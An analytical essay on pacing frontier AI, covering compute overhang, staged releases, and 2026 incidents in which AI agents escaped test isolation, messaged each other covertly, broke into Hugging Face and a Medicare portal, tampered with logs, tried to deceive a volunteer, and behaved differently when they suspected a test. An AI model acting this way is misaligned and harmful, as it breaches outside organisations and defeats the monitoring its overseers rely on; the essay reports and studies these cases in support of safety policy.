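|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing yet | An option to slow down |
| Fist and Khan | Nothing yet | Preparation for a possible slowdown |
| Pachocki | Scaling beyond what safety evidence supports | Slower growth, with stops at safety bars |
| Amodei | Use of new models in research, and progress past safety thresholds | Slower growth without a general halt |
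| AI Futures Project | The pace in all major countries | A gradual curve until 2040 |
| Christiano | Frontier progress, starting now | A slowdown or halt until safeguards are ready |
| Bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders | Superintelligence itself | A permanent ban |

The AI Futures plan comes closest to a smooth curve, but none of the plans sets a doubling time. The Casar–Sanders bill has the most in common with the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, but the letter's prohibition would end once certain conditions were met. The letter had more than 50,000 signatories, according to the newsletter *AISN 65 Measuring Automation and Superintelligence*.

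### What happens after a halt

An overhang forms when a rule stops companies from using something but not from accumulating it. Suppose governments ban new frontier training runs for a year while research and construction continue. During that year, software becomes three to six times as efficient and the largest clusters become 2.5 times as powerful. The first run after the ban could then use 7.5 to 15 times the effective compute of the last run before it. Without the ban, four successive models trained over that year would have reached the same level, each using 1.7 to 2 times the effective compute of the one before.

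These inputs are uncertain. The figure for clusters matches Epoch AI's estimate that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubles about every nine months. The threefold gain in efficiency comes from Genewein and colleagues. Epoch AI's estimate for language models is similar. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. The sixfold figure is slightly above that range to allow for the help AI now gives researchers. At the bottom of the range, the first run would use only 4.5 times as much effective compute. Capability also does not necessarily rise in proportion to effective compute, so a 15-fold increase in compute does not mean a model is 15 times as capable.

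Whether this counts as a jump depends on the trend used for comparison. If efficiency and clusters grew at their usual rates during the ban, the new model would be roughly on the old trend. But people would get a year's progress in one day, after a year with none. If the government had published a slower trend to go with its policy, the new model would be far above that trend.

Supporters of a halt can reply that it would also slow investment and research. Companies build data centres because they expect to sell better models, and a halt would make those sales less likely. Researchers would learn less if they could not test their ideas at full scale. The table shows the effect if clusters grow only 1.5-fold in the year, and the effect if research also runs at half its usual speed. Both slower rates are illustrative.

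| During a one-year halt | Growth in clusters | Growth in efficiency | Effective compute of the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and construction continue | 2.5 times | 3 to 6 times | 7.5 to 15 times |
| Investment slows | 1.5 times | 3 to 6 times | 4.5 to 9 times |
| Investment and research slow | 1.5 times | 1.7 to 2.4 times | 2.6 to 3.7 times |

This reply is stronger for a long halt than a short one. Builders would probably finish the data centres they had already started, and businesses would keep paying for existing models and finding new uses for them. Clusters might keep growing at close to the old rate for at least the first year.

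Governments could also limit the restart to small steps. For example, a rule that each new model may use at most twice the effective compute of the last, with at least three months between models, would allow 16-fold growth a year. If the underlying inputs keep growing 7.5-fold a year, companies will need more than two and a half years to use up the backlog from a one-year halt. If the inputs grow 15-fold, the backlog will hardly shrink. A restart limit can prevent the jump, but it has to stay in force long after the halt ends, and throughout that time any company could get far ahead of its rivals by breaking it.

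Safety bars can cause the same problem without a general halt. While a company works to clear the bar, its clusters grow and its software improves, and once it passes, it can use everything at once. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed an early scheme of this type. A developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities would pause certain research and development activities and notify other developers. A pause that includes research stores up less than one that covers only training, because new ideas don't pile up while research is paused. Waiting periods store up even less. At the growth rates above, effective compute would not quite double in 90 days.

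### Whether to slow early or late

Overhang used to be an argument for developing AI early. In its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that many of its people thought the safest path was for AGI to arrive soon and then develop slowly, partly because there would be less of a compute overhang. If developers waited while cheap chips accumulated, they could suddenly run a newly invented AGI on an enormous scale, and its effect would be much more abrupt than if they had invented it while chips were scarce.

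The argument for starting early is weaker because the supply of chips depends partly on what AI developers do. Pachocki recalls that after OpenAI saw consistent returns to scaling around 2017, it looked for much more compute than it had planned. At the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues estimate, cheaper chips would multiply the amount of compute by about 3.4 over three years, and higher spending would multiply it by another 16. Success in AI attracts most of that spending, so starting early helped create the abundance of chips that it was meant to get ahead of.

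OpenAI was right, though, that early development would produce a series of intermediate systems for researchers to study. Amodei calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Also, chips already in use are not an overhang in the ordinary sense.

But companies can change what they use their chips for. A company that uses three quarters of its chips to serve customers and the rest for research can quadruple its research compute by cutting its customers off. It would have little reason to do this while it lacked the researchers to use the extra chips, but automated researchers would remove that obstacle. A limit on research compute could prevent such a jump, but a cap on individual training runs would not.

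The same considerations affect when to slow down. Waiting would let researchers study models more like the dangerous ones, and an early halt could leave a backlog that makes the later stages faster. But Christiano thinks a late slowdown might not work. He told Patel that the companies' security is too weak, so if one of them built a very powerful system and held it back, somebody might well steal it. The company would then be racing against the thief, and stopping would be too risky. He wants to slow down now so that companies and governments have time to build the security and oversight that a later stop would require.

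That argument strongly supports slowing down early, but not every way of doing it. Governments could introduce a short waiting period and a limit on automated research now without storing up much of a later jump. A ban on large training runs that lets research and construction continue would store up a larger one, so a limit on the restart would need to be in place from the day the ban began.

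## Releasing models in steps that society can absorb

Limits on pace apply to what companies build. Companies can also give everyone else time to prepare by choosing who may use a finished model and when.

Under iterative deployment, a developer tests a model, gives it to a small group, watches how they use it, fixes the weaknesses it finds, and then gives more people access. OpenAI expects real use to show which threats are serious and to guide research on the next generation of safeguards. It has considered limiting access to trusted users when a model is too risky for general release, or withholding the model and releasing only tools and technologies it has developed.

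### GPT-2 and the argument about caution

OpenAI tried an early form of staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs. It released the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. The company worried about fake news and spam. In August it wrote that misuse of the third version, or a finding by one of its research partners, could still change its plan for the fourth.

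The stages produced some useful evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions, which averaged 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. Because the last gain was so small, OpenAI became more inclined to release the full model. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted that it could not know of every threat. But by August more than five groups had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models, so holding back the last version longer would have achieved little.

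In 2025, OpenAI attributed this "outsized caution" to its old expectation that AGI would arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later headed the company's policy research, accused it of rewriting history. He said none of the caution came from expecting sudden AGI, according to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). In his view, OpenAI was already practising iterative deployment, since it had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step.

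The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage's account. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, explained that the gaps between versions left time to analyse risks and benefits. OpenAI's follow-up posts discuss propaganda and spam but not AGI. However, MIT Technology Review reported that the company at first simply withheld the full model and adopted "staged release" in May, so the plan was less consistent than Brundage remembers.

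He worried more about the burden of proof, because he thought OpenAI's new account implied that people need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they act, and "otherwise, just keep shipping". A first stage without reported incidents is weak evidence that a model is safe, especially if the stage is short, because it takes time for criminals to learn what a model can do and for victims to notice the harm.

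Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He wasn't convinced that OpenAI's changes would be that small. Lessons from the last model are least reliable after a large change, when developers need them most.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company declined to release it publicly. It gave the model to about 50 organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. The first partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026).

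The partners used the time to look for flaws in their own software before attackers could. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, that they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which are often maintained by volunteers. It had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14%. Anthropic said this was partly because many of the reports were recent, but it also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to slow down. Companies using a public Claude model on their own code had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they didn't have to wait for anyone else.

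On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had the safeguards needed for a general release. Seven days later Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5. The most likely explanation is that it settled for a less precise safeguard. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passes some questions, including ones about cybersecurity and biology, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vetted partners got Mythos 5, the same model with some of the safeguards removed. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept this split when it upgraded both versions in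 September.

OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. Once the launch began on 3 September, though, OpenAI widened access within days. The first users were selected organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders. The rollout reached Plus subscribers a day later, Notebookcheck reports, and Amazon's cloud customers on 8 September, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

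| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| First users | About 50 organisations | Selected Daybreak organisations |
| Time until public access began | Nine weeks | One day |
| Withheld from the public | Answers to certain cybersecurity and biology questions | Advanced cyber work, such as writing exploits |
| Who can get more | Vetted partners | A small group of testers, then more defenders |

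One day is too little time to patch a serious flaw, since those found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average. Limits on what Astra will do protect the public instead. At launch, it would review code for security problems and help patch them, but it refused to write a working exploit to prove that a flaw was real. OpenAI planned to loosen these restrictions for Daybreak members within weeks. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* also sets out a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and support for people who defend essential services.

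OpenAI also has a commercial reason to widen access. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. A company in that position shouldn't be the only judge of when the next group of customers is ready.

### How long the interval lasts

Small public steps don't help much if a far more powerful model is already in use inside the company, where it can speed up research or cause an accident. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. No schedule for public releases could have contained the unreleased model. A staged release therefore has to start with the company's own use of the model. OpenAI has partly accepted this, as its *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that can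 block internal use of Astra and similar models.

The interval ends when somebody else offers the same capability without the same restrictions. Open-weight models matter most here because anyone can download them, users can strip out their safeguards, and the developer can't take them back. Epoch AI estimates that they are about four months behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimates that two leading Chinese models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

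If defenders get access d months after a company finishes a model, and others catch up after L months, the defenders have

W = L − d

months to prepare, provided that the safeguards on any public version hold. With L at four and d at two, they have two months. Delaying the public version doesn't increase W, but letting defenders in sooner does. Early access has its own risk, because every extra partner is another place from which somebody could steal or misuse the model.

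Four months is short by software industry standards. By convention, researchers who find a flaw wait up to 90 days before publishing it, so that the maker can prepare a fix. If a partner found a flaw on its first day with Mythos Preview and the maker used the full 90 days, users would have about a month to install the fix before an open-weight model might find the same flaw in an unpatched system. Flaws found after the first month might still be secret and unfixed by then.

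Anthropic expects that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. The Glasswing programme grew from 50 to 200 partners in eight weeks, doubling every four weeks. Even at that rate, it would need another 40 weeks to reach 200,000. In the meantime, public models can help many of those outside the programme, but with the most advanced functions switched off.

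### What has to happen in the meantime

Patching has been the most urgent job in 2026, and it is now slower than finding flaws. Software makers publish fixes faster than before, but this doesn't make customers install them any faster, a security manager says in ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery*. Organisations can take months to apply even critical patches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What Fronter AI Models Like Mythos and GPT-Cyber Mean for Modern Cybersecurity*. Research cited in IT Brew's *How CISOs can prepare for a new wave of AI-discovered software vulnerabilities* (2026) found that some attackers start scanning for a newly announced flaw within 15 minutes.

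By 13 November the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch what Mythos had found. That same month, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. The causes remain unclear, but Hendrix and Faler (2026) write in *Bugmageddon?* that the rush to patch may be breaking things, and cybersecurity experts and US officials quoted in CNA's *Patching in the AI age* (2026) suspect the same. Emergency fixes meant to prevent serious events go into core systems within hours, often without full testing.

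Patching everything at top speed is therefore a poor plan. Only 1,363 of the 100,000 flaws, about 1.4%, are known to have been exploited. The true number must be higher because some attacks go undetected, but defenders can still start with the flaws attackers are known to use and the machines exposed to the internet. Developers could help by reporting the most dangerous flaws first, and no faster than maintainers can handle them.

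Defenses against a pathogen can't be sent to everyone overnight like a software update. If an open-weight model can one day help somebody design a pathogen, the safeguards on Fable 5 will no longer prevent it, and the best remaining place to intervene will be where that person orders the materials. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the customer is. Every supplier has to do this, because a buyer turned away by one company can go to another, or split an order among several so that no part looks dangerous. Governments would have to require these checks by law, and they should do so before such models exist.

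Jobs and law adapt even more slowly. Suppose the time horizon keeps doubling every four months and a legislature takes two years to pass a law and bring it into force. After six doublings, a law written for models that can handle one-day tasks would first apply to models that can handle tasks of 64 working days, or about three months. A student on a two-year course faces the same problem. Laws would stay relevant for longer if their duties took effect when models reached a measured level of capability, and workers would be safer with income support that doesn't depend on predicting which jobs will disappear.

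### Whether a slower frontier would slow adoption

Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most enterprise customers "aren't even using the state-of-the-art models to begin with". She expects them to keep adopting AI whether or not newer models arrive. The same article cites an index from the payments company Ramp in which the top 1% of businesses account for the vast majority of the AI companies' enterprise revenue. Chris Selland, who lectures on entrepreneurship, thinks developers have an economic reason to advance only as fast as the market can absorb new models.

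Several of the people quoted sell AI products, and revenue is a rough measure of use because a few very large customers can outweigh many small ones in the total. But the claim is plausible, and if it is right, pacing would do little harm to ordinary businesses, because they could spend years putting existing models to use.

Iterative deployment works less well if a small minority does most of the advanced work. Developers then learn mainly from that minority, and most institutions have little experience of one model when the next comes out. Criminals may adopt new models faster than these institutions do. Ben Colman, whose company Reality Defender sells protection against AI fraud, says that new capabilities show up in attacks on bank call centres three to six months after release, while defence moves "at the speed of procurement". A regulator could therefore widen access according to what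 defenders have done, such as the share of serious flaws they have fixed in essential services. It would set a date only as a backstop, based on when rivals will probably have caught up.

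## Keeping accidents rare while use multiplies

Wider access gives defenders practice with a model, but it also creates more opportunities for the model to do harm. Suppose AI agents work eight times as many hours each year as the year before, which is a doubling every four months. If the chance of a serious event per hour stays the same, there will be eight times as many events each year. To keep the number of events constant, the hourly rate has to fall by a factor of eight each year, or about 16% a month.

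Even keeping the number of events constant may not be enough. If events are independent and λ are expected in a year, the chance of a year without any is e^(−λ), which is 37% when λ is 1. A world that averaged one event a year would therefore fail the scorecard's test for "uneventfully" in almost two years out of three.

| Yearly fall in the rate per hour | Expected events in years 1, 2 and 3 | Chance of no event in each year |
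|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 8, 64 | 37%, 0.03%, practically zero |
| Fourfold | 1, 2, 4 | 37%, 14%, 2% |
| Eightfold | 1, 1, 1 | 37%, 37%, 37% |

For a 95% chance of a year without accidents, the expected number of accidents per year would have to be about 0.05 and stay there while use multiplied.

Independence is a big assumption for AI, because thousands of copies of a model share the same flaws. Suppose events always came in batches of eight with a single cause, and there was one batch a year on average. The average would still be eight events a year, but the chance of a year with no events would be 37% instead of 0.03%. Such a year would therefore be weak evidence of safety, and the bad years would be much worse.

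The hours also have to include the developers' own use. Four of the best-documented accidents of 2026 happened while somebody was testing a model, so counting only customers' hours would have left out the activity that caused them.

### What went wrong in 2026

Before the Hugging Face breach, a warning didn't reach the right people. In May, OpenAI was training several research models it did not plan to release. Agents that were supposed to work alone found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A team at the company saw signs of both in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who dealt with it didn't know about the messages or didn't grasp what they meant. Staff repaired the system and restarted the tests, and from 11 to 13 July agents broke into Hugging Face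 to look for help with a cybersecurity test.

OpenAI noticed on 19 July, when an alert flagged unusual activity on its own network. By then the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the unapproved message board. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* (noze, 2026) adds that about 700 took part in the attack, which illustrates why one cannot treat copies of a model as independent.

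The breach prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into a total of three real organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the cause to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online and nobody had checked. The earliest incidents date from April, and Anthropic found all three on 24 July. In the most serious one, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, harmful code ran on 15 outside systems. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

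In Australia, OpenAI was slow to notice a breach by one of its own agents and then took at least four more weeks to report it. On 19 June, an internal agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company told the Australian government only on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, opened the email the next day and at first rated the impact "low". The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

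The agent had retrieved non-public data and read parts of the portal's internal files, though OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

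The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an accident of its own while testing companies' models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with live internet access. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to deceive a volunteer into accepting harmful code for a public software project, but a human reviewer refused it. The actions began on 25 July and came to light on 28 July through a general security alert, after which staff stopped every run within about an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It had no system for monitoring the tests as they ran. It had also accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and it did not revisit that decision in time.

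| Accident | Began | Developer or tester noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 8 days |
| Anthropic's three organisations | April | 24 July | About three months |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| AISI's test runs | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |

At least five of these accidents meet the scorecard's severity threshold, because AI systems entered the computers of Hugging Face, Anthropic's three organisations and Medicare without permission. AISI's case is closer to a near miss. Any quarterly count remains provisional for months. A regulator counting at the end of June would have recorded none of these events, although at least two organisations had already been breached.

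The true total is certainly higher. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, and it was using about 7,000 specialised chips to search 50 petabytes of records for more incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the four incidents as critical but took months to discover and disclose them.

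Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models did something an evaluator would consider problematic. Many were failed attempts, some came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and most are not known to have hurt anyone. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a small percentage amounts to many cases. Serious accidents also increase with the number of runs. Six bad runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and at the same rate Anthropic could have expected 48 in eight times as many runs.

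### What each safeguard does

Alignment training is supposed to make a model unwilling to do harm even when it has the chance. In July it worked on some agents, which saw what the others were doing and refused to join in. OpenAI partly blames impossible tasks for what the others did. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken task and asking for help or stopping. It is also training models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

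Isolation limits what a model can reach if its training fails. OpenAI's isolation had flaws that nobody knew about, Anthropic's was missing by mistake, and AISI had left the internet open on purpose. OpenAI now wants several barriers between its riskier experiments and the internet, so that no single failure lets an agent out. AISI will no longer grant internet access by default, and staff will have to justify it for each test. Limits on an agent's passwords and permissions, and on who may run the most capable models, reduce what an agent can do if it still gets out.

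Monitoring is meant to catch problems that other safeguards miss. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had the benefit of hindsight, and the next accident may look different.

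Monitoring also gets harder as use grows. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand, a million harmless runs produce 1,000 false alarms, and eightfold growth raises that to 8,000 a year later. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule is sensible as long as there are enough people to follow it. At this rate of growth, OpenAI will need the fully automatic shutdowns it eventually wants for severe cases.

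Several safeguards together can be far better than one. If isolation fails in one attempt out of 100 and monitoring misses one escape out of 20, only one attempt in 2,000 should succeed unseen. But this is true only if the safeguards fail for separate reasons. In 2026, the decision to treat a run as a test often removed several safeguards at once. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it puts around the public version of ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in the same test. At that ratio, a company that protects 99% of its runs would face about half its total risk from the unprotected 1%.

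Outside testing can find dangers that a developer has missed or would rather not see. It has the same weakness, since finding out the worst a model can do requires switching off some of its safeguards. AISI's experience suggests that testers need better containment than ordinary users do, and testers haven't always had it.

Incident reporting lets other organisations fix a fault before it hurts them. Anthropic found its breaches because OpenAI had disclosed one. But companies still report slowly and leave a lot out. Manifold Security examined 59 public incidents involving AI agents and found a median delay of 70 days between the first harmful action and disclosure, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% identified the exact model and version. These figures come from a security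 vendor and cover only incidents that were made public. At eightfold yearly growth, use rises by about half in 70 days, so many more people are exposed to a fault by the time it is disclosed.

Voluntary reporting also depends on a company's willingness to embarrass itself. Earlier in the year, a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, Fortune (2026) writes. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, and OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so. On 16 September the company disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). It promised to publish incidents that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within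 twelve. These deadlines are useful only if they are counted from when staff first notice a problem, rather than from when the company decides it is ready to disclose it.

### Tests that models recognise

All these safeguards rely on people knowing how a model behaves, and the two main ways of finding out are becoming less reliable. The first is testing. In September 2025, Anthropic published Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a technical document called a system card, which reported that the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. Such signs increased from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that the problem is growing.

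The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, in an experiment where it could not complete the task any other way. As a purely hypothetical example, if the model had recognised two thirds of those runs as tests and behaved well in all of them, its rate in the remaining third would be 4.5%, three times the published figure.

OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research ran into this problem in 2025 when they trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its developers' wishes. Covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness made it behave better. So although some of the improvement was probably genuine, nobody could tell exactly how much.

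Mistaking the real world for a test is also dangerous. During Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and went ahead. Opus 4.7 carried on even after recognising that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped when it recognised this. Anthropic finds the newer model's better behaviour somewhat reassuring but warns that three uncontrolled cases can't establish a trend. AISI doesn't yet know when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. If models become more suspicious of tests without getting better at identifying them, they may behave better in tests but worse in real use.

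The other way to find out is to read the model's reasoning. OpenAI reconstructed much of the July breach this way, because the agents often wrote down what they intended to do and sometimes wrote that it was wrong. But written reasoning can leave out what matters. In 2025 Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested this by putting hints in questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. For DeepSeek's R1, the figure was 39%. Written reasoning can also be hard to understand. The o3 model sometimes used strange, repetitive language that researchers at Apollo and OpenAI struggled to interpret.

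Records can be false as well as hard to understand. Greenblatt reports that some agents tried to tamper with logs in July, and noze writes that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake. False records will mislead even a good monitor, so developers need some records that the agents can't alter.

A long accident-free record also takes time to build. If n independent runs produce no accidents, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that accidents happen in fewer than one run in a million therefore takes about three million accident-free runs. If the acceptable rate falls to an eighth each year, the number of runs needed grows eightfold each year. A new model may also have to start its record from zero.

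### Whether complex systems can be safe

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the American sociologist Charles Perrow concluded that some systems will always produce serious accidents. He argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that these systems are both complex, so their parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Adding safety devices doesn't necessarily help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

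The July breach fits this description rather well. An ordinary service for installing software became a link between agents that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI finished rebuilding the service on 8 July, and by the end of that day the agents had regained their message board and the internet. A smaller incident supports Perrow's point about safety devices. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written a program to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran it. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.

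A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied why aircraft carriers, air traffic control and some nuclear power stations have very few serious accidents despite being complex and tightly coupled. The researchers called them high-reliability organisations. They found that staff treated small faults as warnings, trained constantly, checked one another's work and let whoever saw a danger act on it. On a carrier, for example, even the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing.

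By that standard, AISI did well once its alarm went off. OpenAI did badly in May, when people saw the danger but their warning didn't stop anything. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run, which is what the Berkeley researchers would recommend.

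The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the optimists' theory to explain that history better, but he found a series of alarming close calls, some of them caused by safety systems, and concluded that Perrow's did. The optimists can answer that there has never been an accidental nuclear explosion. Perrow's theory also doesn't predict how often accidents will happen. "Inevitable" could mean one a month or one a century, and that difference matters greatly to anyone trying to keep AI uneventful.

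A more important limitation of the evidence from high-reliability organisations is that carrier crews repeat the same operations thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, while AI developers replace their models every few months with ones that have new abilities. AISI's staff made a reasonable decision about internet access and then kept it too long, which is easy to do when the models they are judging keep changing. Faster growth would make good habits harder to maintain. It would do less to weaken Perrow's remedy of loosening the coupling, which would mean sharing fewer services between experiments and leaving more time between changes. This would slow the developers down somewhat.

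### The comparison with aviation

Airlines are a good example of an industry that grew enormously while its accidents became rarer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that a passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968-1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018-2022. That is a 39-fold improvement in just under 50 years, or between 7% and 8% a year. Passenger numbers rose about 14-fold between 1970 and 2019, from roughly 310 million to about 4.5 billion, so safety improved faster than traffic grew.

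AI safety would have to improve much faster than aviation safety did. If use grows eightfold a year, it will grow 14-fold in about 15 months. At that rate, developers would need to match aviation's 39-fold improvement every 21 months to keep the number of events from growing.

Aviation's methods are still worth copying. Investigators who don't work for the airline or the manufacturer look for the cause of each crash, and regulators can order the same repair on every aircraft of that type. Since 1976, American pilots have also been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which shares the lessons without naming the pilots.

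AI has only a rough equivalent. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR has since called for deeper investigations that could trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes address the cause. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder (2026). The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a public body, investigated major cyber incidents until the Trump administration cut it in January 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). Whether governments should require such investigations by law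 is part of the wider problem of getting rival companies to accept common rules.

The comparison with aviation fails in three ways. An aircraft design can stay in service for decades, so what investigators learn from one crash protects millions of later passengers, but a developer may replace an AI model before anyone finishes investigating it thoroughly. An AI agent stuck on a hard task may also try one route after another until it gets past a safeguard, which an aircraft doesn't do. Finally, a crash usually kills only the people on board and perhaps some on the ground, while the harm from an accident with a far more capable AI system might have no such limit.

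Because AI is software, companies could learn from its small accidents much faster than the aviation industry ever did, provided that they notice the accidents and the accidents stay small. A developer can correct every copy of a model within hours, while airlines had to ground the Boeing 737 MAX for about 20 months after a fault in its control software contributed to two crashes. Researchers can also recreate an AI accident thousands of times without hurting anyone, as OpenAI did when it measured how much ChatGPT's normal protections would have helped.

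## Stopping and restarting after a warning

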